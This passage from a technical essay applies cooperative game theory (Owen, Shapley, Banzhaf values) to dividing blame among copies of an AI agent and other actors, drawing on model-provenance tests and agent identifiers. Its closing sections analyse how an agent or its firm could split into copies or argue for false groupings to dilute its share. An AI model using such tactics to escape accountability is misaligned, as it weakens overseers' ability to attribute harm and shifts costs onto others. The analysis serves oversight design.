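Grouping items by similarity removed the gain from duplicates but did nothing against a pure split, in which no item appears twice. Grouping them by recorded source also failed against a pure split, because the items came from different sources. Protecting against this kind of split requires evidence about ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

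That result is discouraging for AI agents because the three-copy example is a pure split, in which each copy does a different unit of work and the units may look nothing alike.

A second experiment started from the true owners and added errors. Without clusters, the gain from near-duplicates was 1.71. Grouping still lowered the gain to 1.13 when the experimenters removed 40% of the correct links. When they added false links between 20% of the pairs from different sellers, the gain was 1.89, so grouping was worse than not grouping. At a false-link rate of 40%, the gain rose to 2.46.

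Much of that damage came from sharing each cluster's value equally among names. A seller with several names in a mixed cluster collects several shares, partly at the expense of the seller wrongly placed in it. In separate runs with 20% false links, equal sharing gave a gain of 1.80, while dividing by the number of distinct items each name contributed gave 1.38. The errors in these experiments were independent, but real errors often depend on one another.

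The way clusters form probably adds to the imbalance. Two items that lose their direct link can stay connected through a third, so a missed link often leaves the clusters unchanged, but one false link is enough to merge two whole clusters.

This chaining also makes it hard to choose a similarity threshold. In a data set of film reviews, 90% of honest pairs with the same label had a similarity below 0.44, but enough pairs were above 0.5 that a threshold there chained different sellers together. The gain was 2.02, compared with 1.90 without clusters. The chains broke up only at a threshold of about 0.78, where the gain fell to 1.01. At 0.95, the gain rose again to 1.92 because the threshold missed most of the near-duplicates.

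The range of usable thresholds depends on the data. For one set of images, Burnat and Davidson predicted before the test that any threshold from 0.78 upwards would work. The gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 at 0.80.

### Both errors in the three-copy example

The table applies the Owen value to the three-copy example under several mistaken groupings. A missed copy counts as a group of one, and so does any outsider not in the AI's bloc.

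| Grouping | AI's total | Outsider 1 | Outsider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy missed | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Outsider 1 merged into the bloc | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One copy missed, outsider 1 merged in its place | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No grouping | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Missing one copy undoes most of the benefit of grouping. The AI's total falls from 1 to 2/3, and missing the other copies too would lower it only to 3/5.

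In the false merge, the bloc's share stays at 1, but its four members, who did one unit each, divide it equally, so the outsider gets 1/4 for a harm that the AI could have caused alone. The number of copies matters again inside a mixed bloc. If the AI had run as a single instance, the Owen value would have given the instance 1 and the outsider 0 despite the same mistake, because the instance would have had a claim of 1 by itself and the outsider a claim of 0.

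Either error can also raise the AI's share. In the nine-copies example, where the payment needs every copy and the operator, the correct grouping gives the AI 1/2. If the grouping misses one copy, there are three necessary players, two of them on the AI's side, so the AI's total rises to 2/3. If the grouping merges the operator into the bloc, the AI's total rises to 9/10. In both examples, the errors move the AI's total towards the share it would get without grouping.

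A false merge may disadvantage someone the evidence wasn't about. For instance, if three firms were all necessary for a harm, wrongly pooling two of them raises the third firm's share of the responsibility.

### What carries over from data to agents

Linking, clustering and computing shares over clusters all carry over to agents, but replacing each cluster with one representative doesn't. A data market can keep one of ten copies of a photograph because the other nine add no information, whereas ten copies of an agent can do ten times the work. If a court kept only one copy of the AI in the three-copy example, the AI would do one unit of work instead of three. The harm would then require all three remaining players, and the AI's share would be 1/3 instead of 1. The calculation therefore has to count the work of every copy in a bloc, except where copies were redundant.

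Burnat and Davidson also show that if the operator's estimate of the value of every set of clusters is off by at most Δ, each cluster's share is off by at most 2Δ, because each marginal contribution is a difference between two values. This is useful for agents because nobody can observe most values of v. For example, if a court's estimates of counterfactual harm are all within 0.05 of the truth, no cluster's share is wrong by more than 0.1, provided the grouping is correct.

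The size of the manipulation gains doesn't apply to blame, because an AI that wants less blame would split in different cases than a seller who wants more money. But the gains do show how much a bad grouping can change the shares.

Two accounts that submit identical data may belong to one seller or to two sellers who happen to hold the same data. Similarly, two agents that behave identically may be copies controlled by one firm or instances of one model used by separate customers. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond the data or behaviour itself.

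### Agent identifiers

An identifier attached to each agent could provide that evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that identifiers would help investigators attribute incidents and act against the particular agents causing harm. Existing access tokens and keys could help, but an IP address may not reliably identify an instance.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell instances apart within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If an AI's copies act on three services and each service assigns its own local identifiers, nobody can connect the records to group the copies without additional information.

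Even a global identifier only distinguishes one instance from another, so it helps count the players but not group them. Grouping requires attributes that several agents share, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls partial identifiers. Its example is two agents from the same release that have the same version tag.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an identifier that records several such attributes, including an agent's creator, deployer, owner and controller. It would also contain a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters, a short code computed from all of its weights. Those four fields would help to group agents by principal, and the hash would help to group exact copies of a model. But a hash changes completely when any weight changes, so it wouldn't link a model to its fine-tuned successors.

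In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether these schemes would work at scale, and listed resistance to tampering among the open problems. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers the whole process of one agent delegating to another. When identifiers are missing, investigators can try to link agents by examining the models themselves.

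### Testing whether two models share an origin

Developers often don't document which model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, have no documented parent. Researchers have therefore developed provenance tests, which estimate whether one model descends from another.

Some tests need only a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parents and a set of control models, then count how often each model produces the same next word or word fragment as the suspect. The test reports a match if one possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every other possible parent and control does.

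On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. On the larger benchmark, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the proportion of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the proportion of correct matches from 95% to 92% because the test also picked up models that were merely similar. The number of controls matters even more. With only four, 55% of the matches were correct on one benchmark and less than 10% on the other.

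In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions instead. They look for questions on which the source model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. A suspect model that repeats these mistakes probably has the same origin. With 40 such questions per source, the test found 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs.

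At the same false-match rate, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4%. Part of the gap arose because the benchmark queried many models in different prompt formats. When every model was prompted in the same raw format, the best earlier method found 81.6%.

Other tests compare the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. If two models are unrelated, shuffling the hidden units of one produces versions that are just as plausible as the original. If the original matches the other model much better than the shuffled versions do, the two probably began from the same random weights. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210, and it worked even when a developer had trained a model on 750 billion further tokens.

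| Test | What it examines | Related pairs found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to random prompts | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to chosen questions | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 69 of 69 | Depends on the tester's significance level |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |

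The last row shows no errors in 107 trials, but the test's true false-match rate could still be almost 3%. Other methods do much worse. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that three earlier fingerprints gave unrelated models an average similarity of 0.69 to 0.75. At a cut-off of 0.5, they correctly rejected between 0% and 28.6% of unrelated pairs.

Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst possible error. Their tool reports a positive match only when the probability is at least 0.9, and labels the evidence suggestive when it is between 0.5 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also warn against attributing a model based on their scores alone.

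The tests also differ on what counts as a relative. In distillation, a developer trains a new model from scratch on an old model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent because they started from different random weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't detect the connection either. Zhang and colleagues count them as related because the old model's mistakes can pass to the new one through those outputs. A court that relied on weights would therefore miss a successor that the developer had distilled instead of fine-tuned.

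Agents can share an origin without belonging to the same bloc. Even a perfect provenance test would link the rival retailers' agents and separate the bank's two models, because it provides evidence about weights and descent but not about goals or control.

### Chains of successors

Chaining is especially awkward for successors because models change gradually. Suppose agreement between versions is multiplied by 0.95 with each update, and two versions are linked if they agree at least 90% of the time. Versions 1 and 3 agree 90.25% of the time, so they are linked directly, but versions 1 and 4 agree only 86% of the time and are not. By version 11, agreement with version 1 has fallen to 60%, yet a chain of links still puts both in one cluster.

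Two unrelated models can come close to that level. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, an unrelated model chose the same answer as the source on 21 of 40 random questions, or 52%.

Whether versions 1 and 11 belong together depends on what happened between them. If every version carried on the same plan, the chain groups them correctly. But if the developer removed the tendency behind that plan in version 6, the chain wrongly joins the versions before and after the change, because no single update was large enough to break it.

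Chains can also run through models that had nothing to do with the harm. Two firms that fine-tune the same open model are both linked to it, and so to each other. A merged model, which combines the weights of several parents, can connect everything that descends from any of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for several parents by returning a set of related models instead of one. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the sets contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. But knowing both parents doesn't determine which family the merged model should join.

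False links accumulate as well. Twenty unrelated agents form 190 pairs, so if a test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs and its errors are independent, it has an 85% chance of making at least one false link. Missed links do less damage. If a test finds each link between three related models with probability 0.878, again independently, it has about a 96% chance of finding enough links to connect all three.

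A stricter rule would require every pair in a bloc to pass the test. This would prevent long chains but split a line of successors at arbitrary points. In the example above, version 3 could form a bloc with versions 1 and 2 or with versions 4 and 5, and similarity gives no reason to prefer either.

It is better to use similarity only to find candidates for a bloc, and to require other evidence before joining them. For successors, that evidence could be a record that one version replaced another in the same role, and signs that the new version took over the plan, such as inherited notes or permissions. Links should also run only between players in the responsibility game, so that two firms aren't joined through a base model that wasn't involved.

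### When membership remains uncertain

Sometimes the evidence will not settle whether the copies form one bloc. An overseer could then list the possible groupings, give each a probability and average the Owen values:

$$\text{share}_i=\sum_{P}\Pr(P)\,\mathrm{Ow}_i(P)$$

where P runs over the groupings. If the three copies are equally likely to be one bloc or to be unconnected, the AI's total is halfway between 1 and 3/5, which is 4/5. Each outsider gets 1/10.

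The averaged shares still add up to 1, and a player who adds nothing to any group still gets 0. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) points out that Owen's model doesn't allow part of one bloc to form an alliance with part of another. Averaging relaxes this restriction, because the average can include a grouping in which one copy sides with an outsider.

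The AI's averaged total of 4/5 is wrong whichever grouping is true. If the copies are one AI, the outsiders pay too much, and if the copies are separate, they pay too little. A civil court would often apply the more likely grouping in full. That gives the right answer more often, but when the two groupings are about equally likely, a small change in the evidence would move the AI's total from 3/5 to 1. Averaging avoids this jump, and over many similar cases the outsiders as a group pay the correct total.

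The probability that a match is correct depends on how common related pairs are, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose one in 100 of the pairs an investigator examines is related, and the test finds 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly matches 1% of the others. A match is correct only about 47% of the time. If such a match were the only evidence for the bloc in the three-copy example, and a common origin were enough to establish the bloc, the AI's averaged total would be about 0.79. If half the pairs were related, a match would be correct about 99% of the time and the total would be close to 1.

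Game theorists have also considered graded unions, in which players belong together to a degree between 0 and 1. One way to turn the degrees into shares is to form blocs at every possible cut-off, compute the Owen value for each and average over the cut-offs. Suppose two copies have a connection of 0.9, the third copy has a connection of 0.6 to both, and outsider 1 has a connection of 0.2 to all three:

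| Cut-off | Players in the bloc | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Three copies and outsider 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Three copies | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Two copies | 2/3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | No bloc | 3/5 |

Weighting each row by the width of its range assigns 0.81 of the responsibility to the AI, 0.12 to outsider 1 and 0.07 to outsider 2. Outsider 1's share is larger than outsider 2's only because outsider 1 has a weak connection to the copies.

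This method uses all the evidence without relying on a single threshold, but it treats the degrees as evenly spaced measures of belonging together, which raw similarity scores are not. With the fingerprints that give unrelated models an average similarity of about 0.7, most cut-offs would put unrelated models in the AI's bloc. An overseer would first have to rescale the scores against pairs of models known to be unrelated.

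## Two alternatives to pooling: adding members' shares and the Banzhaf value

An overseer wouldn't have to find the blocs, or risk getting them wrong, if the scoring rule gave the same result however the agents were grouped. Game theory has two candidates. One gives a group the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values. The other replaces the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, under which two players can merge without changing their joint score.

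### The shell company attack

Markets for training data often count each supplier's whole data set as one player and compute Shapley values among the suppliers, which is the first stage of the Owen value. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of this approach called the shell company attack. A supplier divides its data among subsidiaries, each of which counts as a player, and together they earn more than the supplier would have for the same data. In the paper's example, two groups hold 100 artificial data points each, all from the same source. When the second group splits into two, three or four parts, the first group's value falls, although the data are the same.

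They prove that the attack pays under a condition on the learning curve. Let U(s) be the expected performance of a model trained on s data points from a common source. Splitting a group in two raises its expected total if, for every s,

$$U(s+3)-3U(s+2)+3U(s+1)-U(s)>0$$

Economists call this condition prudence. Learning curves that level off tend to meet it, because each new example improves performance by less than the one before, and the improvements shrink by less each time. Suppose one example produces a performance of 1/2, two produce 3/4 and three produce 7/8. A supplier with two of the three examples gets 9/16 as one player and 7/12 as two, so splitting into two adds 1/48 to its total.

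The proof contains a formula that is useful for AI copies too, since its algebra works for any game. Suppose a player splits into parts a and b, and there are K other players. For each set I of those others, define the overlap of the two parts as

$$\delta(I)=v(I\cup\{a\})+v(I\cup\{b\})-v(I)-v(I\cup\{a,b\})$$

The overlap is positive when the parts duplicate each other's effect and negative when they need each other. The split changes the player's total by

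$$\frac{1}{(K+1)(K+2)}\sum_{I}\frac{K-2|I|}{\binom{K}{|I|}}\,\delta(I)$$

where |I| is the number of players in I. Overlap counts positively when fewer than half of the others have acted and negatively when more than half have. Splitting therefore raises the total if the parts duplicate each other mainly at the start, and lowers it if they do so mainly at the end.

In the three-copy example, suppose the AI splits into one part that does two units and another that does one. Before anyone else has acted, the harm requires both parts, so the overlap is −1. Once both outsiders have acted, either part can complete the harm, so the overlap is 1. Together, the two terms lower the AI's total from 1 to 2/3. If a harm requires everyone to act, the only nonzero overlap is −1, after everyone else has acted, so splitting raises the total.

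### The faithfulness axiom

Lee and colleagues propose that a group's value should stay the same however the players outside it are grouped. They call this axiom faithfulness and combine it with group versions of Shapley's axioms:

- Efficiency: the groups' values add up to the whole.
- Linearity: this is additivity, extended to cover a change of scale.
- Null player: a group gets nothing if no subset of its members adds anything to any set of players.
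- Symmetry: two groups of equal size get the same value if their members can be paired off so that every subset has the same effect as its counterpart.

Only one rule satisfies all five axioms. It gives a group G the sum of its members' Shapley values:

$$F(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. If every player is alone, the four axioms other than faithfulness are Shapley's own, so each player gets its Shapley value.
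2. Now put the members of G together and leave everyone else alone. By faithfulness, each outsider keeps its Shapley value. By efficiency, G gets the remainder, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values.
3. Regroup the outsiders in any way. By faithfulness, G's value doesn't change.

The Owen value violates faithfulness. Suppose a harm requires an AI and two outsiders. Under the Owen value, the AI bloc bears 1/3 of the responsibility if the court counts the outsiders separately and 1/2 if it pools them, although the AI did the same thing in both cases. If the AI runs as a single instance, adding members' shares gives it 1/3 either way.

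Who the outsiders are determines whether this dependence is a fault. If they are two branches of one company, the AI had one counterpart, and the argument for pooling copies also applies to the branches. The objection is much stronger when the outsiders are independent and the court has pooled them by mistake, or when they can choose how to register. Registering as one actor would cut their joint share from 2/3 to 1/2 and shift the difference to the AI's operator.

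The two rules also give the outsiders in the three-copy example different shares, 0 under the Owen value and 1/5 each under the sum. The null player axiom of Lee and colleagues allows the nonzero share because it depends on what a player adds to any set of individuals, not just to whole blocs.

### Tests on logos and patient data

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues calculated royalties for the owners of images used in training. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the logos of four brands, with 30 images each, and then generated 20 images for each brand. A brand's royalty depended on how much its training images had raised the likelihood of the generated ones. When the experimenters split Google's 30 images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, the bloc-level Shapley value raised both brands' totals, while the summed shares barely changed. Under the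 bloc-level value, Google and Sprite each received more than Vodafone even for pictures of Vodafone's logo.

That evidence is from a single run with very few samples, because one sample took almost 30 hours to compute. The exact sum doesn't depend on the grouping, so the experiment only tested whether the estimates were accurate enough to preserve this property.

Another experiment used records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. It grouped the patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index, with between 2 and 18 groups each time. Each of the three age bands was the most valuable under at least one grouping when measured by the bloc-level Shapley value, but adding members' shares always made the youngest band the most valuable. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure would want that kind of stability, since an arbitrary choice of groups shouldn't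 determine which part of a system looks most important.

The sum takes more computation than a bloc's share because it depends on every individual player. Lee and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates a group's sum directly. The number of evaluations it needs grows roughly in line with the number of players, whereas adding up separate estimates for a large group takes a number of evaluations that grows roughly with the square of the number of players. In artificial games with 64, 128 and 256 players and a budget of 20,000 evaluations, the algorithm had a lower average error than seven existing methods.

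But the guarantee assumes that one more data point hardly changes the result once the set is large. An all-or-nothing harm violates that assumption because a single copy can raise v from 0 to 1.

### Why the sum doesn't settle the matter for copies

Faithfulness compares different groupings of the same players, while copying changes who the players are. In the three-copy example, the sum is 1 for a single instance and 3/5 for three copies, which get 1/5 each. The rule is faithful in both cases, and the theorem doesn't require the two totals to match. If a harm needs the AI and two outsiders, the AI's total is 1/3 as one instance and 5/6 as ten copies.

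Adding the members' shares gives the same total whether or not anyone groups the copies, so an AI's operator gains nothing by hiding that they belong together. The operator can still gain by running copies in the first place. The sum is also the copies' total under the Owen value when investigators find no links between them. An overseer who uses the sum will never shift responsibility onto an outsider by wrongly merging agents, but will accept the diluted share of 3/5 in every case like this one.

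Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in data markets, where a group can copy other people's most valuable data points and capture some of their value. They suggest removing duplicates first, and leave a general defence as an open question. Removing duplicates wouldn't help when an agent's copies each do different work.

### Is there a unit that an AI can't multiply?

Copying wouldn't change the sum if the players were units that an AI couldn't multiply. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2002 argument by the computer scientist John Douceur that, without a trusted authority or a scarce resource, a distributed system can't stop one party from taking on many identities. Copies of a model aren't scarce, and by default no one registers them, so the players would have to be some other unit.

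The obvious candidate is work, divided into equal units with each unit as a player. The three-copy example then always has five players, and the AI's total is 3/5 whether it runs as one instance or three. This is consistent only because it applies the dilution to the single instance too. The result also depends on what counts as a unit. In the nine-copies example, where a payment needs nine confirmations and an operator's release, the AI gets 9/10 if each confirmation is one unit, but 18/19 if each confirmation is split into two necessary steps and the release remains one unit.

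Computing power is harder to multiply, because starting another copy doesn't create more of it, and a data centre can measure how much each customer uses. But computing power is a poor measure of harm, because an agent can delete a database using far less of it than another agent needs to write a harmless report.

A third possibility is to count decisions. Nine copies that carry out one instruction add no new decision, so they would enter the game as one player. The sum over decisions then equals the bloc's share under the Owen value, provided each bloc made exactly one decision. Of the three units, decisions best fit the reason for pooling. But somebody has to judge which copies acted on the same decision, and the sum was attractive because it seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

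### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, averages a player's marginal contributions in a different way. It gives every group of other players the same weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S:\,i\notin S}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value is the average harm that player i adds when a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the other players acts. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each possible size of group, and divides that weight equally among the groups of that size.

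In the three-copy example, a player completes the harm if exactly two of the other four have acted. This holds for 6 of the 16 possible groups of those four, so each player's Banzhaf value is 3/8. The three copies' values add up to 9/8, and all five players' values add up to 15/8.

The attraction of the Banzhaf value is a result credited to the game theorist Ehud Lehrer: when two players merge, the merged player's score equals the sum of their separate scores. The reason is simple. Fix a set S of other players who act. Each of the two players, a and b, finds the other already present half the time, so their average contributions add up to

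$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S)+v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{b\})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)+v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{a\})\bigr]$$

The terms with only one of the two players cancel, leaving v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S), the contribution of the merged player. Aziz and colleagues get the same result for voting games by counting groups. When a player splits in two, the number of groups that its parts can turn from losing to winning doubles, and so does the number of groups over which the score averages.

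The protection doesn't extend to three players, because merging two of them can change the score of the third. If two of the three copies merge, the pair scores 3/4, the same as their two separate scores of 3/8 combined. But the remaining copy's score drops from 3/8 to 1/4, so the AI's total falls from 9/8 to 1. Merging the pair with the last copy then leaves the total at 1.

Burnat and Davidson work out how far a split moves the total when a result needs two parties and one of them divides into k names that are all necessary. In a game with n players, let ω with the indices n and s be the weight that a rule gives to a player's contribution to a group of s others. The change in the splitting party's total is

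$$k\,\omega_{k+1,k}-\omega_{2,1}$$

Only these two weights matter, because a necessary player adds something only when all the others are present. The Shapley weights make the change positive for every split, as in other cases where every player is necessary. The Banzhaf weights make it

$$\frac{k}{2^k}-\frac12$$

which is 0 for two names and negative for three or more. A data seller would lose by splitting further, so the Banzhaf value discourages the practice here. In their simulated market, where dividing data among three names paid under the Shapley value, it cost the seller 7% under the Banzhaf value. With duplicated data, the loss was 30%.

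The property that deters the data seller would reward an AI that wants less blame. If the payment needs the operator and all nine copies, each copy scores 1/512. Running as nine copies cuts the AI's total from 1/2 to 9/512, or less than 2%.

### Scores that don't add up to the whole

The operator in that case also scores 1/512, so the ten players' scores add up to about 2% of a payment that all of them made possible. In the three-copy example, the scores add up to 187.5% of the harm. A court can't bill people for nearly twice a loss or leave 98% of it unassigned, so it can't use raw Banzhaf values to divide a bill. Like the degree of responsibility, they are better suited to measuring how often someone's action would have mattered.

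*Necessary players and values* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to how each rule treats a necessary player, one without whom no group achieves anything. The Banzhaf value gives such a player the plain average of v over all the groups it belongs to, while the Shapley value uses an average in which each group size has equal weight. Suppose the payment needs the operator and any one of nine copies. Of the 512 groups that contain the operator, 511 release the money, so the operator's Banzhaf value is 511/512. Nine of the ten possible group sizes are large enough to include a copy as well as the operator, so its Shapley value is 9/10.

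Additivity, the null player axiom and one of these two conditions uniquely determine each rule. The plain average is not efficient when there are more than two players. For example, if a harm needs all n players, each player belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups and only one of those groups causes the harm, so the scores add up to n/2ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1.

The same paper constructs a rule that uses a similar average and produces shares that add up to the whole, but it does not satisfy the null player axiom. In one of the paper's examples, three flat owners share the cost of a lift, and the first-floor owner gives up the service and adds nothing to the cost of any group. Under the rule, that owner receives about 6,700 euros from a project that costs 110,000 euros. The payment may be reasonable as compensation for putting up with the building work, but it would be unreasonable to give an idle copy a negative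 share of responsibility.

A simpler fix is to normalise the scores by dividing each one by their sum. The table compares the results with the sum of the copies' Shapley values.

| What the harm needs | AI as one instance | Copies, raw Banzhaf | Copies, normalised Banzhaf | Copies, sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three units of work (three-copy example) | 1 | 9/8 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
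| The operator and all nine copies | 1/2 | 0.02 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| The operator and any five copies | 1/2 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 1/2 |
| The operator and any one copy | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/10 |

In the first two rows, normalising gives the same shares that made pooling seem necessary. All the players in those rows are interchangeable, so any rule that treats them equally and divides the whole harm must give these shares. In the last two rows, the normalised total is further from the single instance's share than the Shapley total is.

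Normalising also removes the protection for two players who merge, as in this example from Aziz and colleagues, with numbers chosen for illustration. A harm needs 153 units of work. An AI does 204 units and 101 outsiders do one each, so the AI is responsible for everything when it runs as a single instance. If it runs as two equal copies, their raw scores still add up to 1, but the outsiders' scores now add up to about 4. After normalising, the copies' combined share is only about 0.20, whereas their Shapley values would add up to about 0.50.

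Normalising also breaks additivity, because the divisor differs from one harm to the next. Burnat and Davidson warn that their guarantees for raw scores don't necessarily hold for normalised payments, since normalising can turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

### The Banzhaf value with blocs

In 1982, Owen extended the Banzhaf value to games with blocs. The Banzhaf–Owen value uses the same groups as the Owen value, made up of whole outside blocs and some of a player's own partners, but gives them all equal weight. In the notation of the Owen formula,

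$$\mathrm{BO}_i=\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{g-1}}\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{k\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(Q_R\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup S)\bigr]$$

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues point out that this value lacks the bloc-level property, so the members' scores need not add up to the bloc's own score. In the three-copy example, the AI bloc has a Banzhaf value of 1 in the bloc-level game, and the outsiders have 0. Inside the bloc, each copy still completes the harm in 6 of 16 cases, so it scores 3/8. The copies' total is 9/8, the same as without the grouping.

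Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro solved this problem in 2002 with the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value, which uses Banzhaf weights between blocs and Shapley weights inside them. It gives each of the three copies 1/3, for a total of 1, and the AI's total no longer depends on how many copies are in the bloc.

However, the shares of different blocs still may not add up to the whole harm, and each bloc's share depends on how everyone else is grouped. If a harm needs an AI bloc and two outsiders, each of the three scores 1/4. If the court pools the outsiders, their joint score stays at 1/2, but the AI's doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. Under the Owen value, pooling them raises the AI's share only from 1/3 to 1/2.

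## Whether an agent can evade or exploit the grouping

Anyone who has to pay for a harm has an interest in how a court groups the players. A firm that runs an AI will usually want the grouping that makes its share smallest, and which grouping does so depends on the harm.

### Who prefers which grouping

A threshold harm happens once enough work is done, no matter who does it, so copies can substitute for one another. An all-necessary harm needs every participant's contribution, so no substitution is possible. The table starts with the three-copy example, a threshold harm, and ends with an all-necessary harm.

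| What the harm needs | AI's total, copies apart | AI's total, copies pooled | What its firm prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five units (three-copy example) | 3/5 | 1 | Apart |
| One outsider and either of two copies | 1/3 | 1/2 | Apart |
| One outsider and any two of three copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | No preference |
| One outsider and both of two copies | 2/3 | 1/2 | Pooled |

The firm would deny that its copies belong together in the first two cases and insist that they do in the last. The outsiders want the opposite each time, because the shares add up to 1. Their opposing interest gives a court some protection. If the penalty in the three-copy example is 100, the outsiders would spend up to 40 to prove that the copies are connected. The protection is weaker if the firm holds all the records.

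An agent would have little trouble working out which grouping to argue for. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a voter can gain power by splitting is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. But the problem is manageable when the numbers of votes are small, and most disputes about harm would have few players.

### False claims of membership

Suppose A, B and C are independent firms, and a harm occurs only if all three contribute. Each bears 1/3 of the responsibility. If A and B persuade a court that they are one actor, their bloc bears 1/2, or 1/4 each, and C bears the other 1/2. With a penalty of 100, A and B each pay about 8 less and C pays about 17 more.

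A court can't detect the false claim from v alone, because two copies of one AI and an outsider, all three necessary, produce the same responsibility game as A, B and C. Pooling lowers the pair's share from 2/3 to 1/2 in both cases, but only the copies should be pooled, not the two firms. A court therefore needs as much proof from parties who claim to belong together as from parties who deny it.

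A and B each bear less blame only because they split the bloc's share. If A absorbed B and took on the whole share, A would bear 1/2 instead of 1/3. Aziz and colleagues report that a voter who absorbs others always benefits under the Shapley value, so when the value measures blame, an actor can't reduce its own blame by taking over others.

An AI's copies can also gain by appearing in a bloc with outsiders. Across the 52 ways to group the five players in the three-copy example, the AI's total ranges from 1/3 to 1.

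| Grouping | AI's total | Outsider 1 | Outsider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three copies together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone apart | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Two copies together, the third copy with outsider 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| One copy with both outsiders | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the mixed bloc does three units and could cause the harm alone, while the other two copies could not. Those copies get 0, and the mixed bloc's three members divide the whole responsibility. Both outsiders would contest this grouping, since they would bear less responsibility even if everyone were counted separately.

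The third row is more troublesome because the false pairing can also help an outsider. Its blocs do two, two and one units of work, and any two blocs are enough to cause the harm, so each bloc gets 1/3 of the responsibility. If the court would otherwise count everyone separately, the pairing lowers the shares of the AI's firm and outsider 1 and raises outsider 2's. A court that relies on outsiders to expose false claims should check whether a claim helps the outsider who supports it.

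### Which groupings the parties would settle on

In the theory of Hart and Kurz, players compare groupings by the Owen value they would each get. A grouping is stable if no set of players can regroup so that all of them are better off. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* mentions a 1979 theory in which players use Aumann and Dreze's value instead. Under that value, A, B and C would each bear 0 as long as they were not all in one bloc, so they would have no reason to form a false pair.

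Whether it pays to regroup also depends on what everybody else does next. Hart and Kurz considered four possibilities, which Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates in a form that is easier to apply:

- Alpha-stability: players regroup only if they have one arrangement that benefits them all, however the others respond.
- Beta-stability: players regroup if, for each response by the others, they have some arrangement that benefits them all. The arrangement may differ from one response to the next.
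- Gamma-stability: players expect any bloc they leave to break up into single players.
- Delta-stability: players expect the remaining members of any bloc they leave to stay together.

In Abe's example, eight players form the blocs {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. Under the gamma assumption, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 all end up alone. Under the delta assumption, 1 and 2 stay together, and so do 5 and 6. Any grouping stable under gamma or delta is also stable under beta, and any grouping stable under beta is also stable under alpha.

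For blame, being better off means having a smaller share. Applied to A, B and C, the theory gives these results:

1. If everyone is apart, each bears 1/3. A and B can pair up and bear 1/4 each, and C has nobody left to join, so the grouping is unstable in all four senses.
2. If all three form one bloc, each again bears 1/3. A and B can leave together and bear 1/4 each, so this grouping is unstable too.
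3. If A and B are a pair, neither wants to leave alone, because its share would rise to at least 1/3. C would like to pair with A, but A would bear 1/4 with either partner and so has no reason to switch. This grouping is stable in all four senses.

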